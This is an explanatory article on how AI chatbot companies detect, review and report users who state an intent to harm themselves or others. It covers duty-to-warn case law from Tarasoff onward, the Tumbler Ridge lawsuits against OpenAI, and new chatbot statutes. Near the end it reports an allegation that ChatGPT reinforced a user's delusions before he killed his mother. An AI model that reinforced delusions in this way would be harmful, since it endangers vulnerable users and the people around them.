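# How conversational AI handles stated intent to harm oneself and stated intent to harm others

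## The two kinds of stated intent and the steps of a response

Users of conversational AI sometimes write that they intend to hurt themselves or someone else. The companies that run these systems have protocols for how the software and staff respond, and the steps depend on whom the user says they will hurt. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its protocol in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025). When OpenAI detects a user who is planning to harm others, it passes the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to another person, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. OpenAI said it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect people's privacy "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

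The post followed the suicide of a teenager whose parents held ChatGPT partly responsible. In *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt*, the German news site heise online inferred from the sentence about self-harm that OpenAI must know of such cases if it has a policy of not reporting them. The company was evidently detecting both kinds of statement but then handling them differently.

Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) compared the public policies of six AI developers and knew of no company that sent suicide or self-harm cases to the police. Their paper, *AI and Suicide Prevention*, was the primer for a March 2026 workshop on suicide prevention held by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with researchers and civil society groups.

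### Ideation, intent, plan and imminence

Ideation means thoughts of suicide, self-harm or violence, with or without any wish to act on them. Stated intent is the user's own statement that they mean to act on such thoughts. A plan adds details, which OpenAI lists as the target, means and timing in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), its later account of how it handles violence. OpenAI also acknowledges that a user may be dangerous without having stated all three. A suicide plan consists of only means and timing, because the target is already known.

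Imminence is how soon the act is likely to follow. OpenAI notifies the police of risks to others that are "imminent and credible". Under its published protocol for suicide and self-harm, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, weighs the "specificity and imminency" of the risk when it receives a warning about a user from outside its automated systems. Neither company defines imminence in hours or days in these documents, so the people applying the term have a lot of discretion.

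Clinicians have more precise terms for suicide risk. Many use the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) adapted in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* to write test messages at three grades of severity. The mildest is passive ideation, a wish to be dead without any thought of killing oneself ("I wish I could go to sleep and never wake up"). Active ideation is a general thought of killing oneself. Intent, which covers levels 4 and 5 of the scale, is active ideation with some intention to act, with or without a specific plan. Saltz and Leibowicz put planning before intent, and preparation and attempt after it. They also warn that people do not go through these steps in order and can move towards a crisis and back to stability within a single conversation.

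OpenAI has not published a similar series of steps for violence. It mentions "structured criteria" for rating the risk that a user poses to others but does not list them. It says the task is difficult because people bring up violence when they write fiction, study history, argue about politics or feel frightened or angry, and only a few of them are moving towards an attack.

Some people injure themselves without intending to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. Clinicians call this non-suicidal self-injury. Treatment depends on the intent. In dialectical behaviour therapy, which has good evidence behind it for both self-injury and suicidality, therapists teach people who injure themselves other ways to cope with the feeling, while suicidal patients may need more intensive safety planning, which means agreeing in writing on warning signs, supports and emergency contacts. The two problems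 often occur together, though, and past self-injury is one of the most reliable indicators of later suicide risk. Saltz and Leibowicz discuss them together for that reason and because, as of spring 2026, AI systems had trouble telling the two intents apart. OpenAI's August 2025 rule uses the word "self-harm" for both, so its sentence about the police covers both a user who injures themselves to get through a bad evening and one who means to die that night.

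### Five steps at which the branches can differ

The self-harm branch and the harm-to-others branch of a protocol can part at any of five steps.

**Detection.** Automated systems scan conversations and flag some of them. OpenAI uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match known files. Anthropic deliberately makes its self-harm detection broad enough to include users who ask how to help a friend or are working on fiction about suicide. A self-harm flag brings up a banner with crisis services, which does little harm if the flag is mistaken, but a mistaken flag for violence can lead to a stranger reading a private conversation.

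The **reply** is what the assistant writes back. Chatbots now respond to a first mention of suicidal thoughts in nearly the same way. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of them they did so in the first reply. The study tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that companies may add in their consumer apps.

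**Human review.** Escalation means passing a conversation from the software to a person. OpenAI's reviewers read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, enforce the company's rules or send the case for closer investigation.

**Disclosure** means that the company tells someone outside it, such as a parent, a friend or the police. A referral is a disclosure that the company makes to the police on its own initiative. The August 2025 rule left some basic questions open. For example, heise online asked whether the report would go to the police where the user lives or where OpenAI has its headquarters.

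**Action on the account.** OpenAI can disable a user's account, ban their other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

The table shows OpenAI's rule for each of these steps as of 26 August 2025. Later sections report the changes since then. The rule on police referral came under scrutiny after the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

| Step | User means to harm themselves | User means to harm others |
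|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI trains its models to recognise distress; classifiers find replies that break the safety training, and the system blocks them | OpenAI detects users "who are planning to harm others"; it names no method |
| Reply | No self-harm instructions; empathic language; a crisis line (988 in the US, Samaritans in the UK, a helpline directory elsewhere) | No specific reply described |
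| Human review | No procedure described | A small team trained on the usage policies reads the conversation |
| Disclosure | No referral to the police, out of respect for privacy | Possible referral if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm |
| Action on the account | None described | Reviewers can ban the account |

OpenAI described at length how ChatGPT replies to a user who states an intent to self-harm, but gave no procedure for reviewing the conversation. For intent to harm others, the company explained who reads the conversation and who may be told about it, but not what ChatGPT would say to the user. The self-harm steps begin when someone writes that they want to hurt themselves, while the steps for harm to others begin when someone is planning it. Neither set of steps clearly covers a user who writes in a rage that they want to hit their brother but has planned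 nothing.

### How many users state such intent

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

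The newsletter Platformer, in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, converted the first percentage into 1.2 million people a week, out of the 800 million who then used ChatGPT. The number of users has grown by half since. OpenAI reported more than 900 million a week in *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026). Later that year it announced more than a billion active users, as CTV News reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. The investment research firm Sacra reports that Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, put weekly users at 1.2 billion on 2 November 2026. If the percentage were still 0.15%, it would represent 1.35 million people a week in February 2026 and 1.8 million in November.

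Nobody has measured those last two numbers. They are calculated from a percentage that is more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed. Such figures also depend heavily on definitions. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare two well-known estimates, that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 72% of teenagers have used chatbots as companions. They suggest that the two may not measure the same thing.

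OpenAI's October 2025 post has no matching figure for harm to others. It covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) counts both kinds of harm in 185 reports, about half of them first-hand. Eleven involved suicidal ideation, four self-harm and five harm to others. Those five cases suggest that harm to others is more than a theoretical concern, but they are too few for a reliable ratio. All 185 reports concern chatbot use that had gone wrong in some way, so they can't be used to estimate rates among ordinary users.

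### Four reasons offered for the difference

A user who threatens someone else endangers a person who has not consented to the risk and usually does not know about the conversation. ChatGPT can urge a suicidal user to call a crisis line because the person in danger is reading the reply, but it cannot warn a user's former partner or classmates this way. Unless the company tells someone, the user who poses the danger may be the only person who knows about it. On this argument, the user's claim to confidentiality gives way because keeping the threat confidential could harm someone else. OpenAI's decision to limit referrals to threats against others fits this argument, although the company did not state it explicitly in August 2025.

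*The user's autonomy.* In a self-harm case, disclosure is meant to protect the same person whose privacy it takes away, and an adult has some claim to decide who learns of their despair. Privacy, which OpenAI cited, would not by itself justify treating the two kinds of intent differently, because a user who confides a wish to attack someone is also writing in private. Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, appealed to users' "choice and autonomy" in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, which announced a feature that lets adults choose in advance whom the company may alert. Control over disclosure also affects whether people speak at all. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) combines an analysis of Reddit posts with a survey of 202 people who had recent mental health problems. They had most often turned to AI because they feared that telling a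 person would burden loved ones, bring judgement, or have consequences they could not control, and less often because they lacked access to care. If chatbots started to report them, some would presumably stop confiding in chatbots too.

A referral for suicide risk would typically lead to a welfare check, a visit by police or other responders to someone who may be in danger. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that such "active rescue" is often fraught, especially for members of minority groups who face a higher risk of violence from officers. The visit can end in an involuntary stay in a psychiatric ward, and some people avoid helplines because they fear this. These are personal accounts and give no rate of injury, but they describe a risk to the person the police came to save. When officers visit someone who is about to attack others, they may hurt that person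 too, but they may also save the intended victims.

In a footnote to its October 2025 figures, OpenAI explained that it has to accept false alarms to catch a useful share of rare cases. In an invented example, a detector catches 90% of the users who state suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 1.2 billion weekly users, 1.8 million of whom state intent, it would correctly flag 1.62 million and wrongly flag about 12 million. Fewer than one flag in eight would be right, and referring every flagged user would send the police to millions of doors a week. Even a correct flag predicts little about who will die. Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years (quoted by Saltz and Leibowicz).

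Human reviewers could not sort that many cases first. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it already has. The argument from numbers assumes that threats to others are far rarer, so a small team can read them and refer a few. They probably are rarer, but that does not reduce false alarms. With the same 1% error rate, a detector for violence would still flag about 12 million harmless users a week, along with fewer real threats. A company that wants a person to read every flag for violence has to set a much higher threshold for flagging than for showing a crisis banner.

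## Whether a company must warn: the duty to warn, from therapists to chatbot makers

OpenAI's rule on police referrals is company policy, and OpenAI can change it. Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families have asked a federal court in California to decide whether the law obliges the company to tell anyone about a threat. The closest precedents concern psychotherapists. Under American common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, people generally have no duty to control another person's conduct or warn those it endangers. Someone who overhears a threat on a train and does nothing is not liable for what follows. California's highest court made an exception for therapists in the 1970s, and part of the case against OpenAI depends on whether the reasons for that exception also apply to a chatbot maker.

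### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

In the summer of 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore decided to have Poddar committed for observation and asked the campus police to help. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then ordered the staff to take no further steps to commit him. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and on 27 October Poddar killed her.

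This is the parents' version. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court assumed it was true, because the court had to decide whether the parents would have a case if they could prove it. The court held that the parents could sue the therapists.

The judges based the duty on what lawyers call a special relationship. A person can owe a duty to a potential victim if they have such a relationship with either the victim or the person who poses the danger. The therapists had none with Tatiana, but their relationship with Poddar was enough. The judges cited older cases in which doctors who carelessly failed to diagnose a patient's disease had to compensate people who caught it from the patient.

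The duty arises when a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. That may mean warning her, telling people who would pass the warning on, calling the police or doing whatever else the situation reasonably requires. A warning is only one way to meet the duty, and having told someone may not be enough. Moore had told the police, but the parents could still sue over the failure to warn because, on their account, the therapists knew that Poddar was free and dangerous. By the same reasoning, if a company had this duty, it could not assume that a referral to the police would always satisfy it.

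The court refused to set a fixed rule on identifying the victim. A therapist may not have to question the patient or investigate, but sometimes "a moment's reflection" will show who is in danger.

The American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and that patients would stop confiding in them. Justice Clark's dissent cited 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. A court decision led to their transfer to such hospitals anyway, and within a year only seven had done or threatened anything serious enough to send them back. The majority accepted that therapists often get these predictions wrong, but thought the lives that warnings might save justified the risk of unnecessary ones, especially since a warning does not lock the patient up. On confidentiality, they wrote that "the protective privilege ends where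 the public peril begins."

That trade-off looks reasonable for a therapist who warns someone once in a career, but it is much harder to accept for automated detection, where even a small error rate would mean millions of false alarms a week.

Another part of the judgment helps OpenAI. The campus police also knew about Poddar and had briefly held him, but the California Supreme Court found that they had no special relationship with him or Tatiana, and so no duty to warn her.

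### How California wrote the duty into statute

In 1985 the state legislature wrote a narrower version of the duty into section 43.92 of the Civil Code. Psychotherapists are liable for failing to predict or prevent a patient's violence only if the patient has communicated to them a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. They can then discharge the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. The statute removes most liability for dangers that a therapist should have foreseen but did not.

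Later amendments addressed the confusion between warning and protecting. The California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)- Persons of Unsound Mind* (2012) explains that a 2006 change implied therapists could meet the duty by taking reasonable steps other than a warning. In 2012 the legislature renamed the "duty to warn and protect" a "duty to protect" and stated that it did not intend to change the duty's substance. *Back to the Past in California*, an article in a psychiatry and law journal, also describes a warning as only one way to get the statute's protection. The 2012 wording was still in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

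A threat can trigger a therapist's duty to warn even if the therapist hears of it from someone other than the patient. In *Ewing v. Goldstein*, the California Court of Appeal rejected as too narrow a trial judge's ruling that only "the patient himself" could communicate the threat. That case and a companion case arose from the same killing. The patient had told his parents that he was suicidal and wanted to kill his former girlfriend's new boyfriend, and a hospital social worker had assessed him, according to Horty Springer's *Ewing v. Northridge Hosp. Med. Ctr*. Two days later he killed the boyfriend and then himself. In the companion case, *Ewing v. Northridge Hospital Medical Center*, the California Court of Appeal revived the claim against the hospital.

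### Why the duty to warn stops at suicide

Tammy Bellah died of an overdose in April 1973 while a patient of Daniel Greenson, a psychiatrist in Berkeley. Greenson had concluded that she was disposed to suicide and written this in his notes. Her parents, who were spending the academic year in Princeton, sued him for failing to prevent her death and for failing to warn them. Her mother, Melanie Bellah, was a lawyer who is also listed among the friends of the court who supported the Tarasoff parents.

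In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the California Court of Appeal held that a psychiatrist who knows a patient is likely to attempt suicide must take the preventive steps that good medical practice calls for. The patient's parents, the Bellahs, had described a breach of that duty, but the court held that the psychiatrist, Greenson, had no duty to tell them of the risk. It read *Tarasoff* as requiring therapists to keep confidences unless disclosure is needed to avert danger to others, and it worried that a duty to disclose suicidal feelings would inhibit treatment. The Bellahs lost in any case because they had sued too late.

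A psychiatrist in California can thus be liable for neglecting a suicidal patient's care, but not for failing to phone her parents. The California Court of Appeal confirmed the liability for neglect in *Kockelman v. Segal* (1998), when it overturned a ruling that psychiatrists owe no such care to patients they treat outside hospital. The lack of a duty to phone the parents is open to criticism. Tammy's parents had no interest in harming her and might have come home. The court's concern about treatment also applies to violent patients, whose confidences *Tarasoff* had just made less secure. The two cases differ in that the judges thought a third party's safety outweighed confidentiality, but they did not explain why the patient's own life should weigh less.

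In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court considered a case about unlicensed counsellors. Kenneth Nally, who was 24, had been talking to pastors at his church in Los Angeles County. After he survived an overdose, he told two of them in hospital that he was sorry he had not succeeded. The pastors told no one because they assumed that the hospital staff knew about his condition. He shot himself less than three weeks later. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a mental health professional.

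The court found no such duty. It had previously required people to prevent a foreseeable suicide only where a special relationship existed, and those cases involved hospital patients. The pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings, and five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined him in his last weeks. The judges also thought that a duty to refer might discourage people from seeking help, because they would fear that what they said in private could put them in a psychiatric ward. Many people who confide in chatbots give a similar reason for not telling another person. Some of the court's other reasons would not help OpenAI, though, because ChatGPT is a commercial product. The judges were protecting free religious counselling, and said that the legislature wanted to encourage "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial" help.

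California law treats the two dangers alike in some settings. Under a rule quoted in *Tarasoff*, a hospital must use reasonable care if it knows that a patient is likely to "harm himself or others". Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1024* sets out an exception to the privilege that keeps conversations with a psychotherapist out of legal proceedings. The privilege does not apply if the therapist has reasonable cause to believe that the patient is dangerous to himself or to another person or their property, and that disclosure is necessary to prevent the danger.

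Section 1024 makes an exception to the psychotherapist-patient privilege for both danger to oneself and danger to others, but it does not require disclosure. California imposes a duty to warn only for danger to others. A company that refuses to refer suicide cases to the police can therefore point out that even a psychiatrist in California is not required to report them, but it can't claim that suicide risk is too private to disclose under this body of law.

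### Other states and Canada

Most US states have adopted some form of the *Tarasoff* duty, but they disagree about who owes it and to whom. Texas rejected it in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), when the state's Supreme Court unanimously held that mental health professionals are not liable for failing to warn third parties, even when a patient makes specific threats against someone easy to identify. The state legislature had established a confidentiality policy that ruled out such claims. Texas therapists may tell medical staff or the police about some imminent dangers, but they do not have to.

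Virginia accepts the general idea of a special relationship but makes one harder to establish. *Bitter Medicine*, a law review article on the Texas case, notes that Virginia's highest court held in 1995 that the provider must have more control over the patient than a doctor usually does. An ordinary outpatient therapist would rarely have that much control.

The Washington Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016). A psychiatrist, Howard Ashby, had treated a man named DeMeerleer as an outpatient for nine years. DeMeerleer spoke of suicidal and homicidal thoughts but never named Rebecca Schiering or her children, whom he later attacked. The court held that Ashby had to act with reasonable care to protect his patient's foreseeable victims, and that a jury had to decide whether these victims were foreseeable. Ashby had conceded that he had a special relationship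 with his patient, so the case is weaker authority on when one exists.

In Canada's leading case, *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a danger but did not make him liable to victims for staying silent. A defence lawyer had sent an accused man to the psychiatrist, and the man described a plan to kidnap and kill sex workers in a particular area of Vancouver. The court allowed disclosure even though lawyer–client privilege covered the interview. It told judges to ask whether there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the risk is of serious injury or death, and whether the danger is imminent. The test therefore covers threats against a group, which California's statute handles awkwardly.

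### The claims against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge

The shooter killed eight people in February 2026. In June 2025, according to one of the lawsuits, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed the account and that the shooter opened a second one, which the company says it discovered only after the attack.

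The first seven families sued OpenAI on 29 April 2026. They claimed that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous and, separately, that OpenAI decided not to warn the police (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). Teachers, students and a principal sued in September, alleging that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" to stay silent (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*).

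British Columbia sued OpenAI in October, alleging that the company's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. One complaint mentions two such recommendations. OpenAI says its reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

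In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers first argued that any legal action belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report, quotes the company as denying that it has the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier apologised in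 a local newspaper for not alerting the police about the account, an apology that may matter to a jury but does not create a legal duty.

### Testing the comparison with a therapist

OpenAI's wording closely follows California's rule. A standard jury instruction there, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 503A. Psychotherapist’s Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient’s Threat* (2025), requires the plaintiff to prove, among other things, that the defendant was a psychotherapist, that the violent person was the defendant's patient, that the patient communicated a serious threat of physical violence, and that the victim was reasonably identifiable.

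OpenAI is not a psychotherapist, so the claim that this instruction describes fails. But section 43.92 mainly limits liability, and it does so only for psychotherapists. If a judge extended the reasoning of *Tarasoff* to a chatbot maker, OpenAI could not rely on the statute's protection for failing to predict violence, or on its assurance that telling the victim and the police is enough. The plaintiffs have to persuade the court to extend *Tarasoff* in this way, and each part of the comparison between a therapist and a chatbot maker raises a difficulty.

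A regular user's relationship with ChatGPT resembles therapy in some ways. It can last for months, and some users tell ChatGPT things they tell nobody else. Washington's test might suit the plaintiffs best. Brian Schiewe, writing for the law firm Smith Freed, says a special relationship with a wrongdoer can arise there if the harm is foreseeable and the relationship is "definite, established, and continuing". A paid account with a long history could meet that description. However, a therapist accepts a particular patient and takes on professional obligations, while OpenAI opens accounts for anyone who accepts its terms. If having an account were enough, the company would have a special relationship with more than a billion people. *Nally* is also a serious obstacle, since the pastors knew the young man personally and still owed him no duty.

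OpenAI's control over a user is weaker still. A therapist can at least try to have a patient committed, as Moore did. OpenAI can refuse a request or close an account, but in this case the user came back with another account. A ban may even leave the company knowing less about someone who is still just as dangerous. OpenAI does control what ChatGPT writes, and this supports a different kind of claim.

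In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station after a teenager racing to win its contest forced another driver off the road. The plaintiffs did not have to show a special relationship, because everyone must use ordinary care to keep their own conduct from injuring others. The Tumbler Ridge families' claim about dangerous design is closer to *Weirum* than to *Tarasoff*. To win that claim, they would have to show that ChatGPT's replies made the attack more likely, which is why the 1,800 refusals matter.

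The third element is the threat itself. Poddar told a person what he meant to do, whereas a ChatGPT user types to software, and an employee may read the words later or never. *Ewing v. Goldstein* suggests that a claim may survive even if the threat is communicated indirectly, but in that case a therapist did hear of it. If only a classifier has scored a message, it would be a considerable stretch to say that the user has "communicated" anything to OpenAI. This objection is much weaker once reviewers have read the conversation, but they would still have to decide whether it contained a threat. According to Bot Mutiny, the shooter had described "scenarios involving gun violence", which might be a plan or a story.

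The public accounts of the June 2025 conversations do not mention a named target. If there was none, the plaintiffs would struggle to meet California's statutory test, unless the conversations pointed clearly to the school. They would have a stronger case under *Volk*, where the Washington Supreme Court let a jury decide whether the victims were foreseeable, or under the Canadian idea of an identifiable group. If a company can't identify the victim, it can't warn them, so a duty to protect would in practice become a duty to call the police.

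The plaintiffs must also prove that the failure to warn caused the deaths. About eight months passed between the flag and the shooting. If police had received a report in June 2025, they might have seized weapons or arranged treatment, or they might have talked to a calm teenager and left, much as the Berkeley officers did with Poddar.

### Whether reading the conversation creates a duty

OpenAI's staff reviewed the account and debated whether to call the police. Their knowledge helps the plaintiffs legally only if they can first establish a duty on some other ground, even though it makes the company look more culpable than one that had noticed nothing. The California Supreme Court wrote in *Nally* that "mere foreseeability of the harm or knowledge of the danger" does not create a special relationship. The Berkeley police also knew of the danger to Tatiana, but they owed her no duty.

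If the court does find a relationship, the review becomes very damaging, because OpenAI could no longer argue that nobody can predict violence from chat messages if its own staff had predicted it. Justice Mosk, who disagreed with much of the *Tarasoff* majority's reasoning, still accepted the parents' claim because the therapists had actually foreseen the killing. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leaders refused a referral that staff had recommended, much as Moore's superior overruled him when he wanted to act. The California Supreme Court let the claims against both men proceed and left open whether Moore could defend himself by saying that he had followed orders. OpenAI disputes what the reviewers found, so the internal messages from June 2025 may matter more than the chat.

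OpenAI's knowledge would also matter if ChatGPT itself had added to the danger. A footnote in *Tarasoff* discusses a rule that people who later realise their actions have created an unreasonable risk to others must take reasonable care to prevent the harm. The judges did not apply it to the police because nothing suggested that the officers had created the risk. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI could combine the two claims, using the design claim to show that ChatGPT created the risk and the review to show when the company realised it.

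A promise can also create a duty. *Tarasoff* cites an earlier case in which a sheriff promised to warn a woman before releasing a dangerous prisoner but didn't warn her. OpenAI's public statement about referrals is much weaker. The company said that it *may* refer a case, addressed no particular person, and published the statement in August 2025, two months after the flag.

If a company had a duty to warn only if it actually knew of a threat, it would have a reason to monitor less, since a company that scanned nothing could say it never knew. The original *Tarasoff* rule partly avoids this by covering what a therapist *should* have concluded, but that requires a professional standard to measure against. Psychiatry had one, although Justice Clark doubted that it could help predict violence. People who review chatbot conversations have no comparable standard yet. A legislature could avoid the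 problem by requiring companies to review flagged threats and protecting those that follow a set procedure from liability, much as section 43.92 protects therapists.

### Rulings in other chatbot cases

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead, including negligence. A mother had sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge's reasoning was based on the risk the company had created by releasing the product, not on a duty to tell anyone about the boy's messages. The parties later agreed to settle before trial.

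Other suits are pending. The family of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT enabled the attack, as MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* notes. In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and hers is suing in a California state court. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal suit merely because the other existed, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not rule on whether OpenAI owed Soelberg or his mother a duty of care. If a court reaches that question, only the mother's estate could use *Tarasoff*. Soelberg's estate would have to show that OpenAI failed to take the ordinary care it owed him as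 a user.

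## What statutes and privacy rules require and allow

While the courts decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, legislatures have begun to write laws that set duties for chatbot companies. The first such American laws cover only suicide and self-harm. A Canadian bill would also cover users who mean to kill or seriously injure someone else, and the European Union already requires some online services to report suspected crimes that threaten life. Older privacy laws determine when a company may hand over a conversation in an emergency, and most treat danger to the user and danger to others the same way.

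### State laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026, as LexBlog reports. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The bill exempts bots used only for customer service or productivity, simple voice assistants, and video game characters that cannot discuss mental health. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT, even though many people use them only for homework or code.

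A company may offer such a chatbot in California only if it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses any of these, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website. From 1 July 2027, it must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referrals it made and how it detects and responds to suicidal ideation. The reports must not identify users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

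The statute doesn't mention threats to others. A company could comply fully and still have no plan for a user who writes that they are going to shoot their classmates. Even for self-harm, the law covers only detection and the chatbot's reply. It doesn't require a person to review the conversation or require the company to tell anyone. The annual reports will give California a public count of crisis referrals for suicide and self-harm, but no comparable count for violence.

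New York's shorter law requires an AI companion to have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm, and that refers the user to a crisis service, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, which enacted the law, defines self-harm as "intentional self-injury with or without the intent to cause death". Before referring a user who cuts themselves, a company therefore doesn't have to work out whether they also want to die. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate's *Enforcement*. Users themselves cannot sue under the law, according to the National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*.

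A 2025 New York Assembly bill, published by the State Senate, used the same section number as the enacted law but required a protocol for "possible physical harm to others" as well as for suicide and self-harm. The enacted law omits harm to others without explanation. One possible reason is that legislators can tell chatbot operators to refer suicidal users to the 988 hotline, but there is no equally familiar number for people who are afraid they will hurt someone.

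Other states have followed the narrower model. In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson counts nearly a dozen states with recent laws requiring protocols for suicide and self-harm. Attorneys general usually enforce these laws, but California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington also let individuals sue. Hanson mentions no state law that requires a protocol for threats to others. None of the laws sets a threshold at which a chatbot must end the conversation.

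Several of these states, including California, require "evidence-based" methods for detecting or measuring suicidal ideation. Hanson knows of no scalable and highly accurate way to predict suicide or self-harm outside clinical settings. In one test, a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, but not thinking about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. If a detector misses passive statements like that one, the company's annual count of referrals will be too low, and a regulator could mistake poor detection for a low rate of distress.

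A 2026 California bill would go further. According to a California Assembly analysis, companies would have to monitor conversations for "credible crisis expressions", warn the user after the first one, and publish a policy on what happens next. That policy could include suspending the account or notifying "any appropriate contacts or authorities", but the bill wouldn't require companies to notify anyone.

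### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The bill would require chatbot companies to intervene in a crisis, whether a user states an intent to harm themselves or to harm others.

According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a service must immediately interrupt the interaction and direct the user to crisis intervention services if the user voices thoughts of suicide, or says that they mean to injure themselves or to kill or seriously injure someone else. A person, not another bot, must be available there at that moment. McNaughton, Kalinoski and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*, locate this duty in section 51 of the proposed Digital Safety Act, under which the user must be able to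 "interact with a human being".

Thoughts of suicide are enough to interrupt a conversation, but for violence the user has to express an intention. For example, someone who writes that they keep imagining their own death would see the interruption, while someone who keeps imagining their manager's death would not. The interruption is about equally disruptive for both users, so the lower threshold for suicide needs some other justification. The best one is probably OpenAI's observation that people bring up violence for many innocent reasons.

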